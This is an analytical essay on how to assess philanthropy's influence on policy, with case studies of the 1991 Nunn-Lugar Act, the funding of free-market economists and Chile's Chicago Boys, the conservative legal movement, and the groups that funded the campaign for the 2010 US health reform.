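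The physicist Ashton Carter and his colleagues at Harvard were finishing *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a study of what could happen to the nuclear arsenal if the Soviet state fell apart. On 19 November, Hamburg brought Carter, Perry and Steinbruner to meet Nunn and Lugar. Carter presented the findings, then stayed behind with three Senate aides to draft a bill. Two days later he repeated the briefing at a breakfast for sixteen senators. He argued that control of nuclear weapons depended on people and institutions as much as on locks and codes, so nobody could isolate it from the troubles of the surrounding society.

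On 25 November the Senate voted 86 to 8 for the new measure, which provided $500 million for securing and destroying weapons. Nunn and Lugar called it the most abrupt change in Senate opinion they had ever experienced. President George H. W. Bush signed the Act on 12 December, by which time the sum had been reduced to $400 million.

### What changed between the two bills

Soskis notes that some accounts treat the Nunn-Aspin amendment almost as the control in an experiment, because the idea failed without Carter's briefing and passed twelve days later with it. But several other things also changed in those few weeks.

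| Change | Connection to foundation grants |
|---|---|
| Carter briefed senators on 19 and 21 November | Carnegie funded the study, and Hamburg arranged the first briefing |
| Lugar became co-sponsor | He already sat on a Carnegie committee with Nunn, but may have volunteered on his own |
| The bill became narrower and looked less like foreign aid | The Harvard study supported the security argument, which Nunn had been making since the coup |
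| Soviet officials came to Washington asking for help | Some had worked with foundation-funded groups for years |
| Congress was days from its recess | None |

Even the evidence that senators changed their votes is weaker than it looks. Soskis writes that several senators who had voted against Nunn-Aspin switched sides after the briefing. But in the accounts he quotes, the sponsors withdrew the amendment, so there was probably no earlier vote. Senators did change their minds quickly, but a roll call wouldn't show which ones. Carter and Perry also admitted in their memoir that some senators at the breakfast had other reasons for their support. Nunn swore Carter to secrecy about the bargaining.

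The idea of paying to dismantle Soviet weapons predated the briefing. Gloria Duffy, who helped run the resulting programme in the Clinton administration, wrote in the Commonwealth Club's magazine in 2016 that a Harvard-Stanford team, funded mainly by Carnegie, had conceived the approach in 1990 and 1991. She may well be right about the general approach, but the withdrawn amendment already contained money for storing and dismantling weapons, and the senators' aides were working on a similar scheme when Carter arrived on 19 November. The team and the senators influenced each other. A member of the Harvard team recalled that Carter had not gone there to pitch any particular programme, and that Nunn's interest had sped up the study.

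Accounts differ on how Lugar came to join. Richard Combs, one of the aides who drafted the bill, remembered that the briefing impressed Lugar, who then agreed to help Nunn revive the proposal. Lugar said he had been following the issue and approached Nunn himself. If Combs is right, Carnegie's meeting produced the Republican partner as well as the argument, and so led to most of the reversal, but if Lugar is right, the bill would have gained its Republican sponsor anyway. A dated letter from the week of 13 November would do more to settle this than another memoir. Looking for such evidence is the basis of what evaluators call process tracing.

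The Soviet visits have a strong claim too. Sara Kutchesfahani interviewed many of the participants for a doctoral thesis at University College London (2010), which Soskis quotes at length. In her account, the Soviet visitors did the most to give the senators a sense of crisis. Around 24 October, Viktor Mikhailov, the deputy minister for atomic energy, told a group of senators that his country lacked the money and facilities to store and dismantle its weapons, and asked for help. One of her American interviewees said that nothing would have happened without Russian involvement. Nunn-Aspin collapsed about three weeks after Mikhailov's appeal, which suggests that the appeal wasn't enough on its own. But Nunn and Lugar remembered another visit from him at about the time of Carter's first briefing, so they heard the warning and the analysis almost together.

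Kutchesfahani also credits the visitors with turning the discussion from humanitarian aid to American security. Soskis is not convinced, because American researchers had been making the same argument.

Simply subtracting Nunn's concern and the Soviet visits from the foundations' share of the credit would be wrong, because the foundations may have contributed to both. Andrei Kokoshin, one of the visitors, had chaired a US-Soviet committee that grew out of the 1978 Pugwash meeting. He and another visitor, Sergey Rogov, came from a Moscow institute that belonged to a Carnegie-funded research consortium. Nunn and Lugar had been attending Carnegie's meetings for years. But no foundation caused the coup, and Nunn had plenty of reasons of his own to worry about Soviet weapons.

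Kutchesfahani dates the expert network behind the Act to the five months after the coup. If it really formed that late, it is unclear what the previous decade of grants achieved. The best available answer comes from the Harvard team member, who told her that Congress might have had nothing to put in its bill without the project's early findings, and that the experts and the politicians might never have connected without "established prior relationships". This is plausible, though some of those relationships would have existed without Carnegie. Nunn, for example, would surely have known Perry from Perry's time as a senior Pentagon official under President Jimmy Carter. Hamburg's help probably mattered more to Ashton Carter, who had a new study but, by his own account, no audience among people in power.

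Each foundation's contribution is harder to judge than their combined contribution. Soskis left open whether the Harvard experts could have done their research on university money. They might have, since Ford had endowed their centre, so the report could have existed without Carnegie's support but would still have depended on philanthropy. Carnegie, MacArthur and Ford could each conclude that the other two would have replaced its funding, even if the experts would have had little money without any of the three.

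The more careful supporters make more modest claims, which the evidence supports. In a 2007 case study, Scott Kohler called a straight line from the grants to the Act "a gross oversimplification", but insisted that the foundations had shaped the research and helped to arrange the crucial meeting. In a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2014), the Carnegie grantmaker Carl Robichaud listed the programme among several advances in nuclear policy that philanthropy had influenced.

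### A law some months earlier

Soskis thinks Nunn might have got a similar bill through without the Harvard report, since he cared intensely about the subject and had knowledgeable staff. But it would almost certainly have taken longer. On this view, the foundations helped the bill pass sooner, at a time when speed may have mattered a great deal.

Later events give this some support. In March 1992 Nunn and Lugar travelled to Russia and Ukraine with two fellow senators and with Hamburg, Carter and Perry. On their return they got Congress to add factory conversion and housing for missile officers to the programme. Both had been in the Nunn-Aspin amendment, which failed in November 1991, so Congress accepted within about a year some of what it had refused. But Carnegie had helped to pay for the trip, so this doesn't clearly show what would have happened without Carnegie.

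Causing a law to pass can be worth far more than making it pass sooner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unsecured arsenal carried a 2 per cent risk each year of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, and that the programme halved this risk for ten years. The programme would then be worth $10 billion a year, or $100 billion in total. If the grants only brought the law forward by six months, they would be worth $5 billion. That is a twentieth of what a foundation would report if it claimed credit for the whole Act, but still about forty times what Carnegie spent on Soviet and Russian projects in two decades.

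Even the $5 billion figure holds only if the work on the ground also started six months sooner, which is doubtful. Early on, critics blamed delays on funding problems, disputes over procedure and poor coordination between US agencies. Project Sapphire, which removed 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan, took place only in 1994. If a law passed in mid-1992 would have led to the same shipments on the same dates, the rush in the Senate achieved very little. An early law may still have helped by giving American negotiators something to offer Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan while those new governments were deciding whether to keep their weapons.

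The grants also had a later effect that doesn't depend on the November vote. Perry became Secretary of Defense in 1994, and Carter served under him as the assistant secretary responsible for the programme. Laura Holgate, who had worked on the Harvard study, joined the Defense Department in 1993 to help carry it out. If these people ran the programme better than others would have, that could have mattered more than a few months' head start. The evidence for this effect is thinner, because nobody can observe the programme under other managers.

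### Results and criticism

By the end of 2009, according to Lugar, the programme had dismantled or eliminated 7,514 nuclear warheads, 768 intercontinental missiles and 32 nuclear submarines, among other things. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the nuclear weapons on their territory. By 2016 the United States had spent more than $15 billion.

The programme's impressive totals don't measure its effect. Moscow had already agreed to large cuts in the START treaty of July 1991, so it would probably have scrapped many of the missiles anyway, though perhaps more slowly and less safely. Duffy carefully credits the programme with eliminating warheads "or contributing to" their elimination. The chemical weapons work was very slow. American staff first visited the site at Shchuch'ye in 1994, but the destruction plant there didn't open until 2009.

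Three American-backed efforts to keep Soviet weapons scientists from selling their skills have the weakest record. They were meant to pay the scientists for a while and then help them into permanent civilian jobs, but they found new careers for few of the many scientists they worked with. Over time, managers focused more on how many people took part than on how many changed jobs, and cared less about whether participants had dangerous skills. One centre in Moscow counted 67,684 participants between 1994 and 2006. The temporary pay may have kept some scientists from selling their skills, but a count of participants can't show whether it did.

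Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 raised doubts about the programme's greatest success, Ukraine's nuclear disarmament. Some critics argued that disarmament had left the country defenceless, and Bill Clinton said in 2023 that he felt terrible about having persuaded it to give up its weapons. Mariana Budjeryn, a Harvard researcher who spent years on the question, thinks Ukraine made the right choice at the time. It lacked the money to maintain the weapons, many of its missiles were near the end of their service lives, and most of its politicians wanted to be rid of them. Keeping the weapons might have deterred Russia or provoked an earlier war. An evaluator in 2005 would have considered the disarmament clearly good, but one today also has to judge whether Russia would have invaded if Ukraine had kept its weapons.

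In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, the arms-control analyst Krepon argues that this field shouldn't be judged only by visible events, because what doesn't happen is just as important. He counts the absence of nuclear explosions and loose weapons among philanthropy's successes. He is right that prevention produces little that people can see. But we would see the same absence if the danger had been smaller than people feared, so it can't be the main evidence that the grants worked.

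### What an evaluator could have seen in 1988

By 1988 the Avoiding Nuclear War programme was five years old. An evaluator could have counted its publications, its working groups and the legislators at its seminars. Hamburg later recalled that from about 1985 congressional hearings regularly cited work that Carnegie had supported, and the evaluator could have checked this in the transcripts. This evidence would have shown that the programme was active and respected, but foundations were supporting many such programmes, and MacArthur alone had hundreds of recipients.

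She would not have found the Nunn-Lugar bill, or anything like it. The programme aimed to prevent a war between two superpowers, and neither its staff nor its grantees had a plan for what to do if one of them disappeared. That year Hamburg and Nunn met Gorbachev, and Hamburg suggested to him that the Cold War could end by the turn of the century. Nunn told Hamburg afterwards that he might have been a little optimistic.

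The case does not fit Friedman's advice about ideas "lying around" very well. The general idea of cooperative security was available by 1991, but Carter's team finished the study, and the aides wrote the bill, during the crisis. Before then, the field had a group of people who knew the subject and one another, but no finished proposal. An evaluator who required one in 1988 would have wrongly judged the programme a failure.

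Visible results could have misled her too. In the 1970s Ford funded Cornell as well as Harvard and Stanford. In the mid-1980s physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois organised a boycott of President Reagan's planned missile shield, and by 1987 more than half the physicists in the country's top twenty departments had pledged not to work on it. Anyone comparing the grants a year later would probably have thought Cornell was changing policy while Carnegie was paying for dinners. But Cornell's scholars spent less time in Washington than their counterparts at Harvard and Stanford, and were better known for criticising the arms race than for drafting laws with Senate aides.

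To find this difference, she could have asked Nunn and Lugar separately whom they would phone about Soviet weapons. Attendance lists would have shown which legislators came back for a second or third seminar, and whether they came from both parties. She could also have asked Senate aides when they had last used something from a Carnegie grantee, and what for. On these modest measures, Carnegie's network would have done better than most research programmes of the time.

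They would still have let through many programmes that produced no useful result. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that five of a hundred nuclear policy programmes in 1988 could have done what Carnegie's network did in November 1991. All five would pass a test of whether senators from both parties took their calls, but so might ten of the other ninety-five, because senators take many calls. Only one in three of the programmes that passed could then have done what Carnegie's network did. That is still far better than one in twenty, the rate among all the programmes, so a funder should welcome such a test.

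She could not have learned from any test of the programme itself when the Soviet Union would collapse. If the crisis had come in 2000, Hamburg would have been retired for three years, and his successor might have closed the programme long before then.

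## Free-market economics and conservative law: long investments with disputed results

The donors who backed free-market economists after the Second World War waited about thirty years for a crisis that suited them, whereas Carnegie's programme on nuclear war was eight years old when the Soviet Union collapsed. Kramer, then head of the Hewlett Foundation, suggests in *Beyond Neoliberalism*, a memorandum to its board, that these donors' giving may be the most successful philanthropy in history. "Neoliberalism" is the usual name, mostly among critics, for the economists' programme of free trade, deregulation, privatisation and limited government. These ideas certainly spread, but people still disagree about how much the donors contributed and whether the results were good.

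### The Volker Fund and a book nobody wrote

In August 1945 Friedrich Hayek, an economist at the London School of Economics, asked the William Volker Fund, a Kansas City foundation, for $500,000 to start an international society of free-market thinkers. He had just become famous for *The Road to Serfdom*, a book against economic planning. Harold Luhnow, who ran the fund, refused within a month.

*Mont Pèlerin 1947* (Caldwell 2020) uses the letters to trace what happened next. Albert Hunold, a well-connected Swiss, had raised money for a journal that never appeared, and he let Hayek use the money for a meeting. In October 1946 Hayek went back to Luhnow and asked for much less, only the American guests' travel costs, and Luhnow agreed within about a week. In January, after the invitations had gone out, Luhnow wrote that some of the fund's directors had reacted violently to certain names, and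 he proposed a committee to vet the guests. Hayek answered that a delay might lose the Swiss money and that the meeting was hardly worth holding without the Americans. Luhnow then agreed to pay for everyone on Hayek's list, but he also got Hayek to invite several guests of Luhnow's choosing. In April 1947, 39 people spent ten days at a hotel on Mont Pèlerin, above Lake Geneva, and founded the Mont Pelerin Society. Hayek told the group he had found the money purely by accident.

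Hayek had warned Luhnow not to expect immediate results from the meeting. Luhnow did expect a book from another grant. In 1946 he had paid for Hayek to spend four months in the United States and find someone to write an American version of *The Road to Serfdom*. Hayek recruited Aaron Director, who moved to the University of Chicago's law school in the same term that his brother-in-law, Milton Friedman, joined the economics department. Director never delivered the book. An evaluator judging the grant by its purpose would have recorded a failure, but Caldwell thinks it helped create the Chicago School, the group of free-market economists whose best-known member was Friedman.

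Philanthropy Roundtable's *William Volker Fund*, an account written for donors, says the fund "came to the rescue" with a cheque that let 17 Americans fly to Switzerland. It leaves out the first refusal and the attempt to vet the guests. According to Caldwell, at least one American, an editor at *Fortune*, also travelled at his employer's expense. The fund has a better claim to credit for the salaries it paid to support Hayek at Chicago for many years and another Austrian, Ludwig von Mises, at New York University. In 1956 it also sponsored the lectures that Friedman turned into *Capitalism and Freedom*, the book to which he later added his remark about crises.

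Other donors paid to spread the ideas beyond universities. Kramer lists think tanks such as the American Enterprise Institute and, later, the Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute, as well as magazines and alliances with business and churches. All this needed upkeep. At the 15 per cent yearly decay assumed for the drafting team, less than 2 per cent of the readiness that donors bought in 1947 would have remained by 1975. The movement avoided this partly because new foundations took over from old ones. Universities also did much of the upkeep for free, since they paid professors for decades to teach and revise the ideas and train their own successors. A team waiting with a draft law on AI incidents usually has only its grant to pay for upkeep.

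### The 1970s: a window for the other side first

For most of this time, governments followed John Maynard Keynes, who had argued that they should steady the economy through taxes, spending and interest rates. In the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together, a combination called stagflation, and the postwar system of fixed exchange rates collapsed. Keynesian policy no longer seemed to work. Friedman blamed inflation on governments that created too much money, and he offered a remedy. By 1980 voters had elected Margaret Thatcher in Britain and Ronald Reagan in the United States.

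The first American response to inflation was nearly the opposite of what Friedman wanted. George Shultz, a former colleague of Friedman's at Chicago, was President Nixon's budget director. In a conversation printed in the Hoover Institution's *From the Past to the Future* (2020), he recalled arguing unsuccessfully for controlled budgets and steady monetary policy. Arthur Burns, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, had written to Nixon that orthodox policy no longer worked and proposed wage and price controls, which Nixon imposed in 1971. The controls seemed to work until after Nixon's re-election, when shortages followed. Nixon's successor, Gerald Ford, asked Americans to wear buttons with the slogan "Whip Inflation Now".

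Friedman's side had a proposal, a famous advocate and a friend in the White House, but it still lost its first chance. It did better after rival policies had failed in public, a failure that donors had not paid for. An evaluator who counted only the first chance would have scored the whole investment at zero. Shultz was on the winning side, and he attributed good and bad results to the quality of the economics behind them. His account is more useful for establishing the order of events than for explaining why inflation eventually fell.

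### Chile: a plan ready before the coup

Chile had a finished plan before its crisis peaked, and a government agency had trained the people who wrote it. In 1953 Albion Patterson, who represented the US foreign aid agency in Chile, began talks with Theodore Schultz, the head of economics at Chicago, according to Inkstick. The talks led to a 1955 agreement with the Catholic University in Santiago. Pinera (2003) recalls in *How Chile Was Saved* that the agreement ran for three years and that the universities renewed it twice. Matamala, a Chilean journalist, counts 26 Chileans who studied at Chicago between 1956 and 1964, mostly guided by the economist Arnold Harberger. US officials wanted to counter Marxist influence. The professors saw the project as a way to help Chile solve its own problems, according to The New Republic.

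The graduates, later known as the Chicago Boys, took over the teaching of economics at the Catholic University. For years they had little effect on policy, because even the Chilean right supported protected industries and a strong state. Salvador Allende, a socialist, won the presidency in 1970, and inflation reached almost 700 per cent in 1973. In the first half of that year the Chicago Boys wrote an economic programme that people called "The Brick" because it was so heavy. In September the armed forces overthrew Allende, and General Augusto Pinochet took power.

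Rolf Lüders, a Chicago graduate who became one of Pinochet's ministers, said that a programme of this kind was necessary for the coup. If he was right, the programme helped cause the crisis in which it was used. His claim is hard to check, and the generals had many other reasons to act. But it gives funders reason to question the assumption that preparation has no influence on whether a crisis happens.

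The new regime did not adopt the plan at once. The Chicago Boys were one group of advisers among several, and many officers preferred protection and state control. Edwards and Montes (2022), in *Milton Friedman in Chile*, give two reasons why the Chicago Boys slowly gained influence. Gradual measures against inflation had disappointed, with prices still rising by 369 per cent in 1974, and the group's own proposals were at least consistent with one another. On 24 April 1975, 19 months after the coup, the government announced a "National Recovery Plan" of deep cuts in public spending and money creation.

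Friedman had visited a month earlier at the invitation of a foundation linked to one of Chile's largest conglomerates. On 21 March he met Pinochet for about 45 minutes. He recommended a "shock treatment", including an immediate 25 per cent cut to every budget item.

Whether this meeting changed Chilean policy is still disputed. Edwards and Montes concluded that it did not. A Santiago magazine reported in early April that government experts had developed a shock treatment before Friedman came, and several Chicago Boys said the same in interviews. In her biography of Friedman, quoted in Cutrone's *We are all Friedmanites now!* (2024), Jennifer Burns similarly thinks the government had already decided to abandon gradualism and that the Chicago Boys brought Friedman in to prepare it for the change.

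But Edwards reversed his view in his 2023 book, *The Chile Project*. He calls the visit a turning point and argues that probably nobody had even outlined the recovery plan when Friedman met Pinochet. He cites newspaper records and interviews, the same kinds of evidence that had earlier led him to the opposite conclusion. The reviewer in Reason's *The Chicago Boys' Deal With the Devil* wished he had said much more about those records and interviews. Americas Quarterly's *Fifty Years On, the "Chicago Boys" Remain Difficult to Discuss* accepts that the visit seems to have been decisive.

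The witnesses also had reason to play down Friedman's part in the reform, because critics were calling him an accomplice of a regime that tortured and murdered its opponents. People who worked on a reform usually have the opposite bias and exaggerate their side's part in it. Edwards now thinks the Chicago Boys systematically played down Friedman's role. Friedman wrote that he and Harberger had come to check the Chileans' conclusions, approve them and help sell them to the public and the junta. Harberger denied that the visit had triggered the plan.

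These accounts are easier to reconcile if we separate the origin of the idea from the decision to adopt it. Edwards, in *Milton Friedman's 1975 Visit and the Shock Treatment*, an extract from the book, says that Friedman had not read The Brick, although it already contained much of what he recommended. The Chicago Boys didn't need him for ideas, but they hoped he would tip the balance among the generals, and perhaps he did. A draft of the recovery plan dated before 21 March would show that the plan already existed, but not whether Pinochet would have approved it without the visit.

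### A well-prepared plan in a dictator's hands

Friedman told Pinochet that the severe hardship would last for months. Unemployment was 22 per cent in 1976 and stayed very high until the mid-1980s, according to Reason. Inflation fell to 84 per cent in 1977. In 1979 the government fixed the peso to the dollar, and in 1982 the currency and much of the banking system collapsed. The economy shrank by about 14 per cent, and the leading Chicago Boys lost their posts. Critics blame deregulated banks, while Edwards blames the fixed exchange rate, a policy that went against Friedman's teaching.

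Judgements of Chile's longer record depend heavily on the starting year. The economy grew almost 7 per cent a year from 1984 to 1989, but Matamala puts growth at 2.9 per cent a year for the whole dictatorship. The elected governments after 1990 kept most of the market policies and spent more on social programmes, while the economy grew fast and poverty fell steeply. Edwards and Montes note that Chile, Ecuador and Costa Rica had about the same income per head in 1981–85, but by 2017 Chile's was more than twice Ecuador's and about 45 per cent above Costa Rica's. The comparison probably overstates Chile's impressive gain, because the starting years include its worst slump since the 1930s.

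The regime also killed thousands of people and drove about 200,000 into exile. One of Pinochet's former ministers said in 1992 that the economic plan could be so revolutionary because the government was very authoritarian, and Edwards agrees that reform on this scale would have been impossible in a democracy. The Chicago Boys therefore got their plan adopted partly because the government could silence its opponents.

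The Chicago project was excellent preparation: when the government changed, it had produced trained people who trusted one another and had a written plan. But a dictatorship can use a prepared plan as easily as a parliament can, so a funder has to judge readiness separately from results. The Americans who signed the agreement in 1955 were dealing with a democracy and couldn't have known who would be in power twenty years later. People now drafting laws that let a government shut down AI systems can't know who will later hold that power either, so they should ask what the worst government likely to inherit it would do with it.

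### Conservative lawyers learn by failing

Aaron Director never delivered Luhnow's book, but he became one of the founders of law and economics, which studies legal rules through their economic effects. The field later became an early success for American conservatives who wanted to weaken liberal dominance of the legal profession. Steven Teles, a political scientist who later wrote advice for funders with Mark Schmitt, told the story in *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008). *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017), a review for what is now Coefficient Giving, summarises the book at length and calls it perhaps the most impressive of the more than 50 histories Muehlhauser read or skimmed.

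Liberals had a long lead in legal activism. According to Philanthropy Daily, the Ford Foundation alone gave seed money to at least 20 public-interest law firms, which are non-profits that go to court for a cause. In the 1970s conservatives set up similar firms, organised by region. The regional structure tied them to local businessmen, who tended to abandon free-market principles when state intervention helped their companies. The firms also spent most of their effort reacting to liberal lawsuits.

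In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a harsh report on these firms for the Scaife Foundation. He wanted them to organise by issue, move close to Washington, depend less on business and compete for students at universities. He also criticised their habit of filing briefs in other people's cases, since these briefs were easy to count but achieved little. Conservative foundations read the report and gradually shifted their funding. The Institute for Justice, founded in 1991, was among the groups that later benefited. It brought important cases to the Supreme Court and won some.

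Some of the older firms were more effective than this suggests. Decker's *Political Investment, the Grassroots, and Policy Change* describes the Pacific Legal Foundation, which lawyers from Reagan's administration in California started in 1973 to defend the state government against liberal lawsuits. Within a year it was suing government agencies on behalf of property owners instead. In 1987 its campaign won a Supreme Court ruling against one of the state's main tools for opening beaches to the public. A donor who had held the firm to its original proposal would have prevented its best-known victory. Decker concludes that perfectly executed master plans are rare.

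Henry Manne, a law professor who spent decades raising money for law and economics, also failed more than once. A literature review from the Urban Institute compares his attempts. At the University of Rochester in the late 1960s, the administration and faculty supported him, but he couldn't find enough donors. At Emory in the early 1980s, he had funding from the John M. Olin Foundation but too little support from the administration. He succeeded at George Mason University, where he had both conservative donors and a supportive administration. Three attempts are few, but because the same man was promoting the same idea each time, they offer some evidence that he needed both money and a supportive university.

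Manne's courses for judges were more popular. By 1990, 40 per cent of federal judges had attended one, though attendance doesn't show that they ruled differently afterwards. The Olin Foundation paid for programmes at elite law schools, expecting less prestigious ones to copy them. Between 1985 and 1989, Olin and other conservative foundations gave at least $4.45 million to law and economics, and Stanford, Columbia and half a dozen other universities gained Olin-funded programmes. The ideas themselves were unusually productive. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, remembered articles that went from idea to acceptance by a major journal in four days. The field would surely have grown without Olin, though probably more slowly.

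The Federalist Society began in 1982 as a conference of conservative students at Yale Law School. By the end of that summer, its leaders knew officers at the Olin, Scaife and Bradley foundations. The Society badly needed their money because it had no wealthy alumni yet. It organised debates and student chapters. Republican administrations later recruited from its members, and the Urban Institute counts six Supreme Court justices among them. Republican presidents would have appointed conservative judges anyway, so the Society probably had more influence on which conservatives they chose. Its influence also depended on election results and the timing of Court vacancies, which its funders could not control.

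Teles thinks the Society's network grew because its meetings did not directly aim to build one. Lawyers came for the arguments and got to know each other there. If donors had paid chapters for each future judge they introduced, the meetings would probably have attracted more careerists and fewer people worth meeting.

He describes the donors' method as "spread betting". According to Philanthropy Daily, foundation officers who stayed in their jobs for decades made small grants to many people, expecting most to fail. They relied more on their personal judgement of the grantees than on formal measures. That judgement was not always right, since conservative donors had also paid for the regional law firms. The donors did well partly because they were willing to pay a critic and act on what he wrote.

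### Patient donors, business money and luck

People who credit the donors point to this patience. Kramer praises them for giving general support, backing people rather than projects, and accepting goals that were hard to measure. He acknowledges the economic troubles of the 1970s but insists that market ideas did not triumph by themselves.

Muehlhauser accepts much of this story but thinks it leaves out luck and, above all, big business. He suggests that neoliberalism may have succeeded mainly because its policies benefited large companies and rich people, who could afford to promote them. If so, any single grant was less valuable, because someone else who stood to gain might have replaced the Volker or Olin money had it been missing.

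The business explanation has limits too. Matamala reports that two Chilean conglomerates with close ties to the Chicago Boys did very well out of liberalisation, but Edwards describes business leaders who were terrified of the shock treatment. Industrialists fought the removal of tariffs. In the United States, Horowitz thought business money was one of the conservative law firms' main problems. Companies funded the movement but also opposed parts of its programme, often because the reforms threatened their own privileges.

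American environmentalism grew quickly, but neither explanation fits it well. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who chose pollution as a problem needing more government attention rose from 17 per cent in 1965 to 53 per cent in 1970. Foundations helped start many environmental organisations, but Muehlhauser found that ordinary supporters drove the growth far more than a few large donors did, and the movement often obstructed big companies. The law that requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of major projects came from Senator Henry Jackson, and the main environmental groups played almost no part in it. So a movement can win major laws without a small circle of patient donors or the support of business.

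Later accounts by donors and their admirers tend to make the link between grants and results look more direct than it was, as with the Volker Fund's rescue of Hayek. Max Hartwell's 1995 history of the Mont Pelerin Society, though sympathetic and published by a free-market press, describes the society as having "no demonstrably proven role in world affairs", as quoted in DeSmog's *The Mont Pelerin Society (MPS)*. The donors' contribution is most believable where a grant gave someone a post or a platform they would otherwise have lacked, as with Hayek's position at Chicago or the first years of the Federalist Society. Nobody has shown whether Thatcher, Reagan or a conservative Supreme Court would have come later without those grants, or by how much.

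### Learning only from the winners

Muehlhauser concludes that the obvious ways to build a field, such as conferences, fellowships, professorships and research centres, often work. His most detailed case is bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and biology. From the late 1960s through the 1970s, donors and other funders put perhaps $10–20 million into new centres and scholars. When government commissions and courts needed advice on research scandals and the care of dying patients, bioethicists had already done the work that made them the experts.

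American bioethicists also had little competition. For decades, the American Medical Association had left ethical questions largely to each doctor's conscience. In Europe, where medical societies kept their authority over such questions, bioethicists remained secondary figures even though doctors faced the same new technologies. A funder preparing people to advise legislators on AI should therefore find out whom legislators already trust.

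But Muehlhauser chose his cases partly because good sources existed, and few people write histories of fields that fail early. Suppose, with invented numbers, that donors try to build 100 fields. They are patient with 90 of them, and 9 of those succeed. They are impatient with the other 10, and 1 succeeds. Someone who studies only the ten successes will find patient donors behind nine of them and may well recommend patience. They would have to count the failures too to see that the success rate was 10 per cent either way. This is survivorship bias, and histories of philanthropy are especially prone to it because foundations like to commission histories of their successes.

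Muehlhauser does include two fields that grew very little, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. Cryonics preserves dead people at low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them, and by his account companies had preserved only about 250 people since the 1960s. Molecular nanotechnology, which Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s, would use tiny machines to build things atom by atom. Advocates of both sought popular attention before doing much technical work and spoke dismissively of scientists in neighbouring fields, who fought back. According to one cryonics advocate, who may be biased, researchers who studied freezing living tissue changed the rules of their professional societies to keep cryonicists out.

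Nanotechnology's policy window came in 2003, when the US government launched a national nanotechnology programme. Drexler's supporters had been preparing for almost twenty years, but the programme largely excluded him, and their critics, chemists and materials scientists, did the work instead.

Philanthropists funded both fields for decades, so neither failed for lack of patience. Muehlhauser warns that the fields' bad relations with other scientists may have mattered little, because the basic claims of both may be unworkable. A funder also can't estimate how often patient funding fails from two failures chosen by one researcher. That estimate would require foundations to publish what became of every field-building grant they made in a given year, including the forgotten ones.

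### Copying the free-market donors

When Kramer wrote his memorandum in 2018, he believed the free-market consensus had worn out, much as the Keynesian one had by the 1970s, and he took Brexit and the 2016 US election as signs of this. The memorandum describes the rise of neoliberalism under two headings, changing circumstances and movement building, and uses the same headings for the proposed replacement. He wrote that critics of free markets worked in isolation from one another and had produced plenty of criticism but no comprehensive alternative. He wanted philanthropy to help them turn that criticism into a programme and a movement, as earlier donors had helped Hayek and Friedman do.

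Teles had warned that copying the conservatives' organisations exactly would be the most serious mistake their imitators could make, because those organisations were built to solve problems specific to conservatives at the time. Kramer mostly copied how the donors worked, which is easier to defend. Muehlhauser's point about business is a bigger problem, because ideas such as stronger antitrust law and a more equal distribution of wealth would cost many rich people money. Hewlett therefore can't count on the kind of support that free-market ideas attracted.

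Hewlett committed $50 million to this work in 2020, but there seems to be little public evidence of what the money has changed. Both American parties have moved away from free trade, which fits Kramer's prediction. But this is weak evidence that the grants worked, because by his own account the old consensus was already breaking down in 2016, before he made his proposal. Supporters can fairly reply that 2026 is too early to judge. Eight years after the Mont Pelerin meeting, most economists still thought Friedman's ideas eccentric, and the first Chilean students had not yet left for Chicago. By that standard, however, Hewlett could give the same reply until the 2040s. Problems can be visible sooner. Seven years after the Pacific Legal Foundation opened, Horowitz could tell donors that the conservative law firms were in the wrong places, relied on the wrong backers and spent too much time on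 briefs that achieved little.

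## Deciding who deserves credit: the US health reform of 2010

Nobody has shown how much any one foundation's money mattered in passing the Affordable Care Act, which President Barack Obama signed in March 2010. Yet the question seems easier to answer here than for the rise of free-market economics, where the donors' part is hard to measure partly because the story spans thirty years and several countries. The final campaign for the Act took less than two years, much of its budget is public, and a historian interviewed dozens of participants while they still remembered it.

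The Act created regulated marketplaces for private health insurance, subsidised people who couldn't afford it, required most people to have it, and expanded Medicaid, the public programme for the poor.

### The coalition and its money

Health Care for America Now (HCAN) was a coalition of trade unions and progressive groups that campaigned for reform. According to Soskis's *The Impact of Philanthropy on the Passage of the Affordable Care Act*, it raised more than $47 million before the Act passed. Of this, $26.5 million came from Atlantic Philanthropies, Chuck Feeney's foundation. The coalition's own members gave about $9 million, individuals $6 million (mostly George Soros) and the California Endowment $4 million. Atlantic was based in Bermuda, so the limits on lobbying by American foundations didn't apply to it.

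HCAN spent a little under $20 million on advertising and more than $17 million on field work. Nine tenths of the field money went to existing groups in 43 states. These groups brought constituents to legislators' offices and supporters to public meetings.

Planning for the coalition began in 2007 and its public campaign in July 2008, though sources differ on the start date. Soskis gives July 2007 in one place and says the Act passed a year and a half later, but it passed 32 months after that date. Elsewhere he dates the launch to July 2008, after more than a year of planning, and Philanthropy Roundtable also dates it to that summer. *Naming the Problem*, by the political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013), reports that Atlantic paid for planning in 2007 and began its main funding early in 2008.

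Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of mostly conservative donors, repeats the claim that the Act would probably have failed without Atlantic's money. Feeney was less sure. He had supported the work at first, but came to dislike the foundation's prominence in progressive politics. At a board meeting in July 2010, he said he doubted anyone could tell whether Atlantic had made a real difference. The chairman replied that the White House had been saying HCAN's work had made a huge difference.

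### The funders who came earlier

Atlantic arrived after most reformers had already agreed on an approach. President Bill Clinton's attempt at health reform had failed in 1994, partly because supporters of a single government insurer had rebelled against his plan to keep private insurance. Over the next decade most reformers settled on a compromise that kept private insurers but regulated them. The Democratic presidential candidates still disagreed widely about health care in 2004, but by 2008 the main contenders had nearly the same plan, modelled on a law that Massachusetts had passed in 2006.

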